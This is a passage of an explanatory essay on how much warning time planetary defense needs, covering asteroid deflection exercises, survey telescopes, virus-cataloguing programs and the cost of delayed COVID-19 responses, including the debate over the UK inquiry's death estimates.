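In April 2024, US officials rehearsed a response to a hypothetical asteroid with a 72 percent chance of hitting Earth on July 12, 2038. Its size was uncertain, from 60 to 800 meters wide. The officials had fourteen years of notice, but the asteroid's orbit allowed spacecraft to reach it only about every two and a half years. NASA calculated how many launches each method would need in each window, first for an asteroid of mid-range mass and then for one heavier than 90 percent of the possibilities. The ion beam in the table is a modern way to push an asteroid slowly, in which a spacecraft fires its engine exhaust at the asteroid for years.

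| Launch | Method | Launches, middling mass | Launches, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Nuclear | 1 | 1 |
| June 2026 | Ion beam | 3 | 18 |
| September 2027 | Impactors | 1–2 | 7 |
| July 2028 | Nuclear | 1 | 1 |
| July 2028 | Ion beam | 4 | More than 20 |
| May 2029 | Impactors | 1–2 | 8 |
| July 2029 | Nuclear | 1 | 1 |
| July 2029 | Ion beam | 11 | More than 20 |
| July 2032 | Impactors | 1–2 | 7 |
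| July 2033 | Nuclear | 1 | 1 |
| July 2033 | Ion beam | Not feasible | Not feasible |
| August 2034 | Impactors | 2 | 12 |

Delay affected the ion beam most. A spacecraft launched in 2026 could push the asteroid for eight years, but one launched in July 2029 could push for only about three, and the number of launches needed rose from 3 to 11. Delay mattered less for impactors. For a heavy asteroid, launching in 2032 required no more spacecraft than launching in 2027, because the geometry of each encounter mattered as much as the date. A single nuclear launch was enough in every window.

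Development schedules ruled out some of the options. A spacecraft that flies alongside an asteroid, as the nuclear and ion-beam missions require, normally takes about five years to build. The launch windows in June 2026 and July 2028 were two and four years away, so at the normal pace the first such launch would have been in July 2029, when the ion beam was already a poor choice.

Scouting data would also have arrived late. On a normal schedule, a flyby scout could return data by July 2028, ten months before the May 2029 impactor launch, though NASA noted that nobody knows how late engineers can still adjust a design. A scout that stayed beside the asteroid could not return data until December 2032, in time to inform only the last two launches, one nuclear device in 2033 or as many as 12 impactors in 2034.

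### An exercise with 17 years of notice

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group rehearsed its response to a different hypothetical asteroid for a 2025 conference. In the scenario, the notification came on August 1, 2024, with a 1.6 percent chance of an impact on April 24, 2041. The chance rose to 10 percent by October and would have reached 100 percent in August 2025. Cano and colleagues assumed that a scout spacecraft would take three years to build and launch if it only flew past the asteroid. They assumed five years for one that stayed beside the asteroid, or four if engineers reused past designs.

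In the exercise, the flyby in April 2028 showed that the asteroid was about 150 meters wide and would hit somewhere along a 470-kilometer strip of Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but its mass could still be anywhere from 2 to 7 million tons. The second scout arrived in the summer of 2032. A push works best near the asteroid's closest point to the Sun, which it next reached in October 2032. Eight of the 17 years had passed before the first deflection.

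That left eight and a half years. By the rule of thumb, the longest deflection under discussion, about 15,350 kilometers, required changing the asteroid's speed by nearly 2 centimeters per second. With each impact limited to a tenth of escape velocity, roughly 0.8 centimeters per second for this asteroid, that would take at least three impacts. The group's detailed analysis called for four to seven impactors, plus the scout to check the result of each impact.

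The planners compared two ways to handle the asteroid's unknown mass. In one, they launched the first impactors before the scout arrived, small enough not to break even the lightest possible asteroid, and sent a second batch once they knew the mass. In the other, they built every impactor after the scout had reported and launched more than two years after its arrival. The results were comparable, because building the impactors to exactly the right size made up for the later launch.

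Ion-beam missions needed two to five spacecraft, depending on the direction and distance of the deflection. One carrier with several nuclear devices could deflect the asteroid far enough at any of its close approaches to the Sun in 2032, 2034 or 2037, but not in every case in 2039.

The planners also had to choose which way to move the impact point. Moving it north required a shift of only about 7,400 kilometers, but if the deflection fell short, the asteroid would land on densely populated parts of Africa or Europe. Moving it south required twice the distance, but the path mostly crossed open water, and impactors could push this asteroid only in that direction. Cano and colleagues left the choice to governments. Engineers cannot finish sizing the spacecraft until governments decide, so the political negotiation would also have to fit within the 17 years.

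### Building the hardware before the threat

In 2010 the committee judged that none of its four responses was ready for use on short notice, and that designing, building and launching a mission typically took more than half a decade. For the nuclear option, the container that carries the explosive and the fuse that sets it off would take longer to prepare than the explosive itself, which the committee described as a package about a meter long weighing less than 220 kilograms. A spacecraft closing at 10 kilometers per second crosses the last 150 meters in 15 milliseconds, so the fuse has to work faster and more precisely than those made for use on Earth. The committee thought it would be very challenging to build the container and fuse and fit them to a rocket in under a year.

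The committee estimated that designing and testing the container and fuse before anyone found a dangerous asteroid could cut the delay between decision and launch by perhaps 100-fold, which would turn a year into about four days. A rocket would also have to be waiting, and the flight would take just as long. Suppose the flight takes two years and the device has to go off within two and a half. With a year of preparation, the reaction time is three years and the urgency ratio is 1.2, which is too late. With the parts ready, the reaction time is about two years and the ratio is 0.8.

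Long-period comets, which fall in from the far edge of the solar system, would probably be discovered only shortly before impact. The committee concluded that stopping one would generally require a spacecraft that was ready to launch when the decision was made. A scout can also arrive sooner if it is already built. In the 2024 exercise, an existing scout could have launched within months and reached the asteroid in January 2026, two and a half years before one built on a normal schedule.

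Nobody has tested nuclear deflection on an asteroid, and some of the obstacles to using it are political. NASA listed policy and legal questions among the difficulties. The committee also considered a future in which countries no longer kept nuclear weapons for defense. Governments would then have to accept a slower response or find safeguards that let an organization keep a few devices only for use on asteroids.

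A cheaper option is to do only the design work early. In the 2025 exercise, when the impact probability was 10 percent, the planners recommended starting the initial design of scouts and deflection missions immediately and leaving the expensive construction for later. Design takes about one of the three years needed for a flyby scout, and two of the five needed for a scout that stays beside the asteroid. If the asteroid had turned out to be harmless, the agencies would have lost only the cost of the designs.

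## How does cataloguing a hazard in advance create warning?

Deflecting an asteroid takes years of notice, so astronomers have to find it long before its final approach. They therefore try to find every asteroid that comes near Earth, whether or not it looks dangerous, and calculate its future path.

A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times, and software picks out points of light that have moved against the stars. Measurements over several nights give a rough orbit. Computers then project the orbit forward under the gravity of the Sun and planets to find dates when the asteroid and Earth could be in the same place. For example, astronomers discovered the asteroid 2026 MT1 in June 2026. The ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter July 2026* (2026) puts its total chance of hitting Earth in 2052 or 2102 at about 1 in 120,000. If it turns out to be on course, people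 will have had at least 26 years of warning.

As with 2024 YR4, more measurements usually show that the asteroid will miss. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) describes how radar measurements in March 2021 helped astronomers rule out the last possible impacts by Apophis, including one in 2068. Together with telescope observations, they cut the uncertainty in Apophis's position during its 2029 close pass from hundreds of kilometers to a few.

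A catalogue lowers the risk from asteroids without anyone moving one. Suppose asteroids of a certain size hit Earth once in 10,000 years on average, which is a 1 percent chance per century. If astronomers have found 95 percent of them, and none of those will hit in the next century, the chance drops to about 0.05 percent. If they have found only 45 percent, it is still 0.55 percent. (This assumes that the undiscovered asteroids are no likelier to hit than the others were.)

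Most of the remaining danger comes from asteroids that nobody has found. 2026 MT1 was among the ten highest-rated of the 1,992 objects on the European Space Agency's risk list, yet it scored −3.5 on the Palermo Scale. That score means its risk was about 3,000 times lower than the average risk from objects at least as large over the same period.

### What the surveys have found

Astronomers found the first near-Earth asteroid, Eros, in 1898. The number of known near-Earth asteroids passed 40,000 in November 2025, and about a quarter of those had been found in the previous three years, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *We've now found 40,000 asteroids that could pose a threat to Earth*. By December 2026 the number was 43,227, plus 125 comets, according to ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026).

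Astronomy's *How we track near-Earth asteroids* (2025) traces the organized search to 1994, when the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. The first goal was to find objects wider than a kilometer. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of objects at least 140 meters wide by 2020. In 2014 NASA's inspector general reported that the agency had found only 10 percent, although the search budget had grown tenfold to $40 million, according to Stars and Stripes (2022).

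NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 asteroids wider than a kilometer and estimates that 50 remain undiscovered, so the catalogue is about 95 percent complete at that size. It lists 11,373 asteroids wider than 140 meters and estimates that 14,000 remain undiscovered, which makes it about 45 percent complete. In February 2026, NASA's Kelly Fast was still using the rounder figure of 40 percent (The Washington Times, 2026). The catalogue includes only a tiny fraction of the smallest objects, since an estimated 1 billion near-Earth objects are at least a meter wide.

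In ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026), Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, says the goal was missed because telescopes are not sensitive enough, particularly for asteroids far from Earth.

### A simulation of the Rubin Observatory

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should help find faint asteroids. Its 8-meter telescope began a ten-year survey of the sky on June 30, 2026 (Rubin Observatory, 2026). Astronomers expect the survey to raise the number of known near-Earth objects to about 127,000. The surge has not come yet; according to ESA's December newsletter, discoveries for 2026 were still a few hundred behind the 2025 pace.

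Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors*, asked how many asteroids on course for Earth the survey would catch. Real impacts are too rare to supply a sample, so they made one. They took 135,000 asteroids from a model of the near-Earth population, picked those whose paths cross Earth's orbit, and shifted each asteroid's timing so that it and Earth would reach the crossing together. This gave them 17,424 synthetic impactors with realistic orbits. (The method guarantees a very close approach, within about 6 million kilometers, but not an exact hit.)

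They then ran the impactors through a program that simulates each of Rubin's planned images, including where the telescope points and how faint an object it can detect. An asteroid counted as discovered only if it appeared at least twice a night on three nights within 15 days, the minimum the software needs to link the sightings into one orbit.

| Width of asteroid | Number simulated | Share discovered | Median warning if discovered | Share found over a year ahead |
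|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 14,419 | 10.5% | 12 days | 0.4% |
| 20–50 m | 2,747 | 26.8% | 22 days | 2.1% |
| 50–140 m | 199 | 50.3% | 106 days | 10.1% |
| Over 140 m | 59 | 79.7% | 1,218 days | 39.0% |

The bottom row is the least certain because the sample has only 59 large asteroids, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 68 to 88 percent for the share discovered. The figures in the last column are probably all too low. For the large asteroids, the paper's breakdown by warning time adds up to 64 percent instead of 79.7, so it leaves out about nine of the 47 discovered. If all nine were discovered more than a year ahead, the 39 percent would become 54.

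The small asteroids that the simulated survey missed were mostly too faint, while the large ones were usually bright enough but were not photographed on enough nights. About ten of the 12 large impactors it missed appeared in at least one image that the software could not link to others. Cheng and colleagues also tested a system modeled on the planned Argus Array, which would photograph the whole visible night sky about once a minute but could not detect objects nearly as faint as Rubin can. On its own, this system found 61 percent of the large impactors and 0.2 percent of the smallest, mostly in the last few weeks before impact. The researchers recommend using the two together, since Argus would catch some asteroids that Rubin photographs too seldom.

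The simulation by Cheng and colleagues excludes the longest warnings by design, because it spreads impact dates evenly over the survey's ten years. An asteroid due in the second year could give at most two years of warning, and the average maximum was five years. The sample would not include an asteroid found in 2028 that will hit in 2075, although a catalogue is meant to provide that kind of warning. When the researchers excluded impacts in roughly the first two years, the median warning for large asteroids rose by 233 days.

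The same choice also raises the share discovered, because every asteroid in the sample comes close to Earth during the survey, when it is easiest to see. In another simulation, which included impacts after the survey ends, the survey found 70.4 percent of large impactors. The predicted share is about 53 percent for all near-Earth objects above 140 meters, many of which will stay far away over the next decade. The simulation limited to impacts during the survey therefore measures how well Rubin would warn of impacts in the next ten years, and is a weaker guide to how complete the catalogue will be.

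### Hours of warning, and the blind spot

Astronomers have discovered 13 asteroids shortly before they hit. Chow, Jurić and colleagues (2026), in *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST*, list the 11 found by the start of 2026, all discovered less than a day before impact. The widest was about 5 or 6 meters, too small to do much harm. The team expects the Rubin Observatory to add one or two discoveries a year of asteroids at least a meter wide, typically about a day and a half before impact. That would nearly double the current rate but cover only about 4 percent of such impacts.

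The 13th, 2026 RW1, was 80 centimeters wide and broke up off northwestern Australia on September 6, 2026, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Just hours before impact* (2026). Devillepoix (2026) reports in *2026 RW1 = CERNQ52* that a team in Perth had five hours' notice but no flight that would get them close enough in time, so they found a photographer in Broome, 780 kilometers from the predicted point, who recorded the fireball.

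A telescope can photograph an asteroid before impact without anyone being warned in time. According to *Newsletter June 2026* (2026) from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, a telescope in Hawaii recorded the asteroid 2024 UQ nearly two hours before it hit, but the sighting did not reach the page where astronomers share new candidates until almost nine hours after the impact. The alert for 2026 JN4 went out about two and a half hours before impact. It was based on six observations, and the possible impact points stretched from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

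Telescopes on the ground also have trouble seeing asteroids that approach from the Sun's direction, because those are in the sky only by day or in twilight. The Chelyabinsk asteroid and 2024 YR4 both came that way. Rubin will not remove this gap, since nearly all discoveries in the simulation came from the part of the sky facing away from the Sun.

NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to look closer to the Sun. It will orbit 1.5 million kilometers from Earth and detect the heat that asteroids give off, so it can find ones that reflect little light. A sunshade about 6 meters long, with 864 solar cells, will keep sunlight off the telescope (sorae, *小惑星を探す望遠鏡の巨大な日よけ NASA宇宙望遠鏡「NEOサーベイヤー」の組み立て進む*, 2026). NASA (2026) announced in October that the sunshade was ready, though the spacecraft is still in development.

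NASA OIG's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that a shortage of funds forced a new plan for the telescope in 2022, which moved the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The Space Review reports that NASA has since aimed to launch as early as the fall of 2027. The telescope should meet the 140-meter goal after 10 to 12 years of operation, between about 2037 and 2040, which is 17 to 20 years after the deadline Congress set. Each year of delay means one year less warning of every asteroid that only this telescope would have found.

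### Four conditions for a catalogue

The asteroid catalogue works because asteroids have four features, and the same method would work for other hazards, including AI, only if they had similar ones.

For a catalogue to give warning, the population of hazards has to be countable and change slowly. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they are missing from how often their telescopes detect known ones. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids in new images are already in the catalogue, it is about 95 percent complete. The entries also stay valid, because few new large asteroids arrive in a human lifetime.

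Warning also requires a known law of motion. The law of gravity lets astronomers forecast an asteroid's path for decades from a few weeks of observed positions. Without it, the catalogue would list asteroids but not the dates of possible impacts.

Cataloguing requires sensors that can detect the hazard without anyone's cooperation. Asteroids reflect sunlight and give off heat regardless of what people do, and no one is trying to hide them. The blind spot near the Sun results from geometry, so a better-placed telescope can fix it.

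Lastly, people must be able to see the hazard long before it does harm. Small asteroids obey the same law of gravity as large ones, but they are so faint that telescopes can usually detect them only days or weeks before impact.

Astronomers cannot catalogue most long-period comets in advance, for a similar reason. These comets take more than 200 years, and sometimes millions, to orbit the Sun, and spend nearly all of that time too far away for any telescope to see, so astronomers have never observed most of them. Gravity governs their paths too, although jets of gas from the warming ice push them slightly off course. In January 2013 astronomers discovered a comet that passed about 140,000 kilometers from Mars 21 months later, and for a while they could not rule out a collision. If it had been heading for Earth, 21 months would have been too short even to build and launch a simple scout spacecraft,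 which takes three years. In 1983 another comet passed less than 5 million kilometers from Earth about two weeks after its discovery.

Better telescopes can give more warning of the biggest comets. Bernardinelli–Bernstein, which is more than 100 kilometers wide, first appeared in images from 2010, but astronomers did not notice it until 2021. It will reach its closest point to the Sun in 2031. Comets on short orbits are easier to catalogue. The latest near-Earth comet, discovered in 2026, orbits the Sun every 22 years, so astronomers can treat it much like an asteroid.

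### Cataloguing viruses

Some disease researchers have tried to build a similar catalogue of animal viruses that might start a pandemic. PREDICT, a program that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded from 2009 to 2020, sampled wildlife, livestock and people in about 30 countries and found more than 900 new viruses. *The Global Virome Project*, a 2018 article in *Science* by Carroll, Daszak and colleagues, proposed a much larger search. It estimated that mammals and birds carry 1.67 million undiscovered viruses from the families that matter most, that 631,000 to 827,000 of these could infect people, and that finding about 70 percent of them would take ten years and $1.2 billion. In 2021 USAID started DEEP VZN, a $125 million program that aimed to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses in five years.

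At PREDICT's pace of roughly 95 a year, finding all 1.67 million viruses would take more than 17,000 years. DEEP VZN's upper target was only 0.7 percent of the total. The Global Virome Project's supporters expected cheaper sequencing and a bigger budget to make discovery much faster. But viruses mutate, and some swap genes when two of them infect the same animal, so a list of viruses goes out of date in a way that a list of asteroids does not.

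The bigger problem is that viruses have no equivalent of the law of motion. Nobody can read a virus's genome and calculate whether it will spread between people, let alone when it will first infect one. Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen made this argument in a 2018 *Nature* comment. Only a few of the very many animal viruses ever cause epidemics in people, so researchers have too few examples to learn which ones will. They wanted money to go to monitoring infections in people who live and work close to animals, rather than to prediction.

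COVID-19 supports them, at least in part. In 2013, researchers in Wuhan collected a bat virus whose genome later turned out to be about 96 percent identical to that of the virus behind the pandemic. This first sample of a close relative came about six years before the harm, longer than most of the warnings in the Rubin simulation. But it did not show when or where an outbreak would happen, and no one recognized it as a warning until the outbreak had started.

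Forecasting is only part of the case for virus discovery, though. Before 2019 some coronavirus researchers had correctly identified SARS-like bat viruses as a group that could infect people. A catalogue of related viruses also gives drug and vaccine developers something to test against. In 2017 researchers showed that the antiviral remdesivir worked against bat coronaviruses in the laboratory, and in 2020 doctors were giving it to COVID-19 patients. PREDICT also trained thousands of people and improved laboratories in countries where new diseases are likely to appear, which can speed up detection of any outbreak, including one caused by an uncatalogued virus.

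The most serious objection is that looking for viruses that could cause a pandemic may create the danger. People who catch bats and handle samples can infect themselves, and a laboratory that stores thousands of unknown viruses can have an accident. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries more that experiments will identify a virus that would spread well between people and that someone will publish its genome. Anyone with the skill to assemble viruses from DNA could then make it, and Esvelt estimates that thousands of people already have that skill. By contrast, publishing an asteroid's orbit does not make the asteroid more likely to hit Earth.

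The objection applies most strongly to the laboratory tests that would show which viruses are dangerous, and less to sampling animals. But those tests are also what would turn a list of unknown viruses into a warning, so a program without them would be safer but would predict even less. USAID closed DEEP VZN in 2023, two years into its planned five.

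## What does a day of delay cost when a hazard doubles every few days?

No catalogue can yet predict which virus will start the next pandemic, so officials usually respond only after people have started infecting each other. At first an outbreak grows exponentially, because each infected person infects several others, who do the same. The time infections take to double, called the doubling time, stays roughly constant until many people become immune or change their behavior.

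If N people have caught the virus so far and the doubling time is d days, then N × 2^(t/d) people will have caught it after t days. Suppose a government has a measure that would stop the growth, but uses it x days late. Growth continues for x more days, so infections, and the deaths that follow from them, end up larger by a factor of

2^(x/d)

| Delay | Doubling every 2 days | Doubling every 3.5 days | Doubling every 7 days |
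|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 41% more | 22% more | 10% more |
| 7 days | 11 times as many | 4 times as many | Twice as many |
| 14 days | 128 times as many | 16 times as many | 4 times as many |

A lost day increases infections by the same percentage whenever it happens. With a doubling time of 3.5 days, a day's delay adds 22 infections by the next morning if there are 100, and 22,000 if there are 100,000. If the early delay makes the whole response start a day later, it raises the final toll by the same 22 percent, even though it adds far fewer infections at first.

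The formula assumes that the doubling time is constant and that a measure works as well late as early. It cannot hold for long, since 5 million infections would become 80 million after two weeks, more than the population of the UK. Officials also need to know the doubling time. If they think it is six days when it is four, they will expect infections to rise fivefold over two weeks, but the actual rise will be elevenfold.

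Late action also lengthens the restrictions, because cases can fall much more slowly than they rise. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated that England's confirmed cases grew by 21% a day before the measures of March 2020 and fell by 4% a day under lockdown. At those rates, undoing one day of growth takes nearly five days of lockdown. In their simulation, acting a week earlier cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

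### When tracing stops working

Early in an outbreak, health workers can stop it by finding infected people, asking whom they have met, and getting those contacts to stay at home before they infect anyone else. Everyone else can carry on as normal. But each case takes hours of work, so a team can handle only a limited number of cases a day.

Suppose a country can trace 500 new cases a day and now has 100. If cases double every 3.5 days, it will reach its limit in about eight days, which is the intervention time for expanding the team. If hiring and training take three weeks, the urgency ratio is 2.6 and the new tracers arrive too late. A team twice the size would have reached its limit only 3.5 days later. Past the limit, tracers miss some contacts, who infect others and add to the untraced cases. Tracing can work again only after a broader measure brings cases back down.

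Delay therefore removes response options as well as adding harm. Arnold and colleagues note that few countries had enough capacity at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to control it by testing, tracing and isolation alone. The UK government gave up routine community testing and tracing on March 12, 2020. On March 16 it advised people to avoid social contact, and on March 23 it ordered them to stay at home.

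Baroness Hallett, chair of the independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 2 Report* that the inadequate test and trace system had made a national lockdown more likely. She also thought that the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary, if the measures of March 16 had come sooner. In her view, by mid-March ministers had to impose one, but it was "through their own acts and omissions that they had no choice".

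Officials were also further behind than they knew, because limited testing hid much of the spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says it became clear on March 13 that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. If cases double every 3.5 days, an outbreak four times larger than estimated is a week further along than officials thought.

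Estimating how deadly the virus was also took time. In *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, the Imperial College London epidemiologist Neil Ferguson (2023) told the inquiry that on February 11 his group published its first estimate of the share of infected people who die. The government's modeling committee did not report such estimates until after March 1, because it wanted comparable results from several independent groups. If infections were doubling every four days, they grew about 27-fold in those 19 days. An earlier consensus might not have changed policy, so the wait was probably not responsible for all of that growth.

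### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

In November 2025 the inquiry reported that a mandatory lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to July 1, 2020 by about 23,000, or 48 percent. The figure comes from a model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021), by Knock, Whittles and colleagues, including Ferguson.

The model divides the population into age groups and stages of illness, treats care homes and hospital wards separately, and simulates how people move from one stage to the next. Knock and colleagues fitted it to each of England's seven health service regions, using records of deaths, hospital admissions, bed use, swab tests and antibody surveys. They let the trend in transmission change only on dates they chose to match government announcements and measures. To simulate an earlier lockdown, they moved the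 dates and ran the model again.

The model estimated 48,600 first-wave deaths with the actual lockdown dates and 25,600 with earlier ones. The range for the earlier dates was 15,900 to 38,400, so locking down earlier could have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. Locking down a week later would have raised deaths to 132,800.

A 48 percent saving corresponds to about one doubling, but the week probably included nearly two doublings, since Ferguson estimates that the doubling time in mid-March 2020 was 3.7 to 4.2 days. By the formula, moving everything a week earlier should then have cut deaths by around 70 percent.

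Growth in the model seems to have been somewhat slower than Ferguson estimated, since a week's delay multiplied deaths by 2.7, or about one and a half doublings. Care homes probably explain much of the rest of the difference. Knock and colleagues found that care-home outbreaks were very hard to slow once they had started, and that reducing how often the virus got in made little difference. Care homes accounted for 28 percent of deaths. If those deaths had stayed the same and all the others had fallen by a factor of 2.7, the total would have been about 26,400, close to the model's 25,600. This is only a rough check, because an earlier lockdown would presumably have prevented some care-home deaths too.

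Arnold and colleagues used a simpler method and found a larger effect. They modeled only the growth in confirmed cases and assumed that the same share of cases would die regardless of date. In their model, acting a week earlier cut cases by 74 percent and saved about 34,000 lives by June 1. The drop in cases is almost exactly what we would expect, since growth by a factor of 1.21 a day multiplies cases by 3.8 in seven days.

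In February 2026 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation told the inquiry that its summary risked misleading readers about the model. Ferguson had confirmed that his team modelled moving both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier, but the summary mentioned only the lockdown. Moving the lockdown alone would have done less, because people were already cutting their contacts in the week before it. Arnold and colleagues estimated that cases grew by only 6% a day under the voluntary measures. Replacing a week of that growth with a week of lockdown would have halved infections on every later day, but total infections would have fallen by less than half because the earlier ones would still have happened.

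The regulator also objected to the summary's statement that modeling had "established" the figure. The inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that this wording was too definitive. He maintained that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and that the main report was worded more carefully.

The estimate covers only the first wave. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the inquiry did not suggest that the UK's death toll for the whole pandemic, about 227,000, would have been lower. Knock and colleagues warned that a smaller first wave could have led to a larger second one, unless the government had also introduced its autumn measures earlier.

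### Other estimates

In a US study that Arnold and colleagues cite, Pei and colleagues estimated that acting one week earlier would have prevented 54 percent of reported deaths by May 3, 2020, and acting two weeks earlier 89 percent. The first week would have avoided about one doubling of deaths, and the second about two more. The second week may matter more because fewer Americans had changed their behavior at that earlier point.

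The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes similar results elsewhere. Yang and colleagues estimated that China would have had about 41,000 cases by the end of April if it had acted five days earlier, and about 352,000 if it had acted five days later. This 8.6-fold difference over ten days implies a doubling time of 3.2 days. For Germany, Dehning and colleagues found that a five-day shift in timing changed the number of cases at least threefold.

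These studies support each other less than they seem to, because they all assume the measures caused the slowdown. They then calculate what would have happened if the slowdown had come earlier or later. If something else caused part of it, they all overstate what the measures achieved.

### What the critics dispute

*Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (Wood and Wit, 2021) tests this by rebuilding the Knock model. R is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an epidemic shrinks when it falls below 1. In the original model, R stayed well above 1 until just before lockdown. Wood and Wit let the transmission rate change smoothly at any time, instead of bending only on the chosen dates, and corrected some of the delays between infection, symptoms and hospital. In the rebuilt model, R probably fell below 1 some days before each of the first two national lockdowns.

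They concluded that the model gave no sound basis for estimating how many people would have died with a different lockdown date. They did not conclude that lockdowns had no effect. Their result suggests that earlier steps, such as advising people to work from home and closing schools and pubs, did more than Knock and colleagues implied.

This weakens the case that the legal order was necessary, but it does much less to undermine the case for acting early. If voluntary changes and closures ended the growth, the harm from delay came from starting them late, and they could have started a week sooner. That is consistent with Hallett's view that earlier restrictions might have made a lockdown unnecessary, but harder to reconcile with a precise figure for the deaths that an earlier lockdown would have prevented.

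Other critics cite *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, a meta-analysis by the economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024). It combined studies that compared places with different rules and found that lockdowns in spring 2020 had a relatively small effect on deaths. The IEA, a British free-market think tank, gives their estimate as a 3.2 percent reduction compared with less strict policies such as Sweden's. In *Did lockdowns work?*, the same economists report a larger reduction, 10.7 percent, from studies of specific measures. The economist David Paton argued in UnHerd (2025) that such results make it not credible that one extra week could have nearly halved deaths.

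But the two kinds of study measure different things. Herby and colleagues counted even one compulsory measure as a lockdown, and estimated the average effect of compulsion across Europe and the United States. They left out studies that looked only at timing, because these would exaggerate the effect of the average lockdown. Knock and colleagues estimated what would have happened if one country had made all its changes, including voluntary ones, a week sooner. Even if compulsion added little to what people were already doing, making all those changes a week later could still lead to many more deaths.

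Herby and colleagues accept the doubling arithmetic in principle, provided that lockdowns work, but doubt that the timing of lockdowns mattered much in practice. They report that European countries and US states hit early and hard had many deaths and those hit late had few, regardless of when they locked down. This may be evidence that early voluntary precautions mattered, because people in places hit late had seen the news from Italy and could change their behavior while infections were still rare.

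Paton also cites a study in the journal *Health Economics* that did not find lower excess deaths in countries that acted earlier. Such comparisons can mislead because a government facing a worse outbreak may act sooner, which makes early action look useless. Herby and colleagues think this bias is fairly small, since governments mostly copied their neighbors instead of reacting to their own death counts. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of an order shifted the peak in cases and deaths by only about a day on average, but the effect was much stronger in regions that acted late. It did not measure how many people died.

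Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argue the assumptions behind the 23,000 figure cannot be tested. That is largely true, because nobody can rerun March 2020. They are wrong that the modeling was not published in a peer-reviewed journal, as it appeared in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021.

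In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) estimated that the UK's measures saved at most 3 million years of life and cost about £1 trillion. That is more than £300,000 per year of life, over ten times what the health service normally pays for a new treatment. This is a stronger argument against long restrictions than against early ones, because a government that is going to impose restrictions anyway could make them shorter by starting sooner, as in Arnold and colleagues' simulation. Ferguson told the inquiry that officials never formally compared the costs of overreacting and underreacting.

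### Noticing a new pathogen sooner

Detecting a hazard a week sooner helps as much as deciding on a response a week sooner, as long as the later phases take no longer than before. A virus that doubles every 3.5 days can grow fourfold in the seven days that the 7-1-7 target allows for detecting an outbreak.

Doctors usually notice a new disease when several patients have the same unexplained illness. By then many more people have it. Knock and colleagues estimated that about 2.6 percent of infected people in England went to hospital. At that rate, if doctors in a city become suspicious after 20 unusual cases, and patients reach hospital ten days after infection, about 800 people had the virus ten days ago. If infections double every 3.5 days, the number is now nearly 6,000.

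Sewage testing can detect infections without waiting for patients to seek care. Infected people shed genetic material from many viruses into the sewers, often before they have symptoms or without ever having them, and one sample can cover hundreds of thousands of people. Most wastewater programs test for particular viruses, so they cannot find an unknown one. Untargeted sequencing reads a sample of all the genetic material present, and software then searches for signs of a new threat, such as a sequence that resembles a known dangerous virus or one that steadily becomes more common. Most of the material sequenced comes from bacteria, so a laboratory may need billions of reads to find a handful from a rare human virus.

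In 2024 the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the US nonprofit SecureBio, reported on a test of software that looks for signs of genetic engineering. The software raised 14 alerts from 35 billion pairs of sequencing reads. Thirteen were false alarms that staff could quickly dismiss, and one was a real engineered sequence derived from HIV. The team's best guess was that a system costing about $1.5 million a year could detect an engineered virus before 0.2 percent of people in the monitored areas had caught it, if people shed it as they do the COVID-19 virus.

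In a city of 5 million, 0.2 percent is 10,000 people. By the estimate above, doctors who became suspicious after 20 patients would detect the outbreak about three days before sewage testing did. If they needed 100 patients, perhaps because it was flu season and the cases were spread over many hospitals, sewage testing would detect it first, by about five days. Sewage testing has a larger advantage for a virus that spreads for months or years before making people ill, as HIV does. If a sample waits a week in a laboratory queue, the outbreak doubles twice in the meantime.

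The system would also work less well for some viruses. Influenza leaves much less genetic material in sewage than the COVID-19 virus does, so more people would have caught a new flu before sequencing found it. Pooled nasal swabs, such as those from airport travelers, may suit respiratory viruses better, but each pool covers far fewer people than a sewer does.

Recent results show that sewage testing works for known viruses. Researchers in Houston found measles virus in sewage collected on January 7, 2025, about ten days before the city's health department reported two cases in the same area. Their method targets genetic material from thousands of known human viruses. In November 2025, German authorities announced finding wild poliovirus in a Hamburg sewage sample from October, without any known patient. Polio paralyzes only about one in 200 infected people, so sewage testing can detect it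 well before hospitals do.

Untargeted sequencing is growing but still covers few places. By the end of 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory and its partners had sequenced more than 1,000 sewage samples from 27 sites in nine US states. They have not yet had to identify a new pandemic virus, so the 0.2 percent figure remains an estimate.

### Vaccines in 100 days

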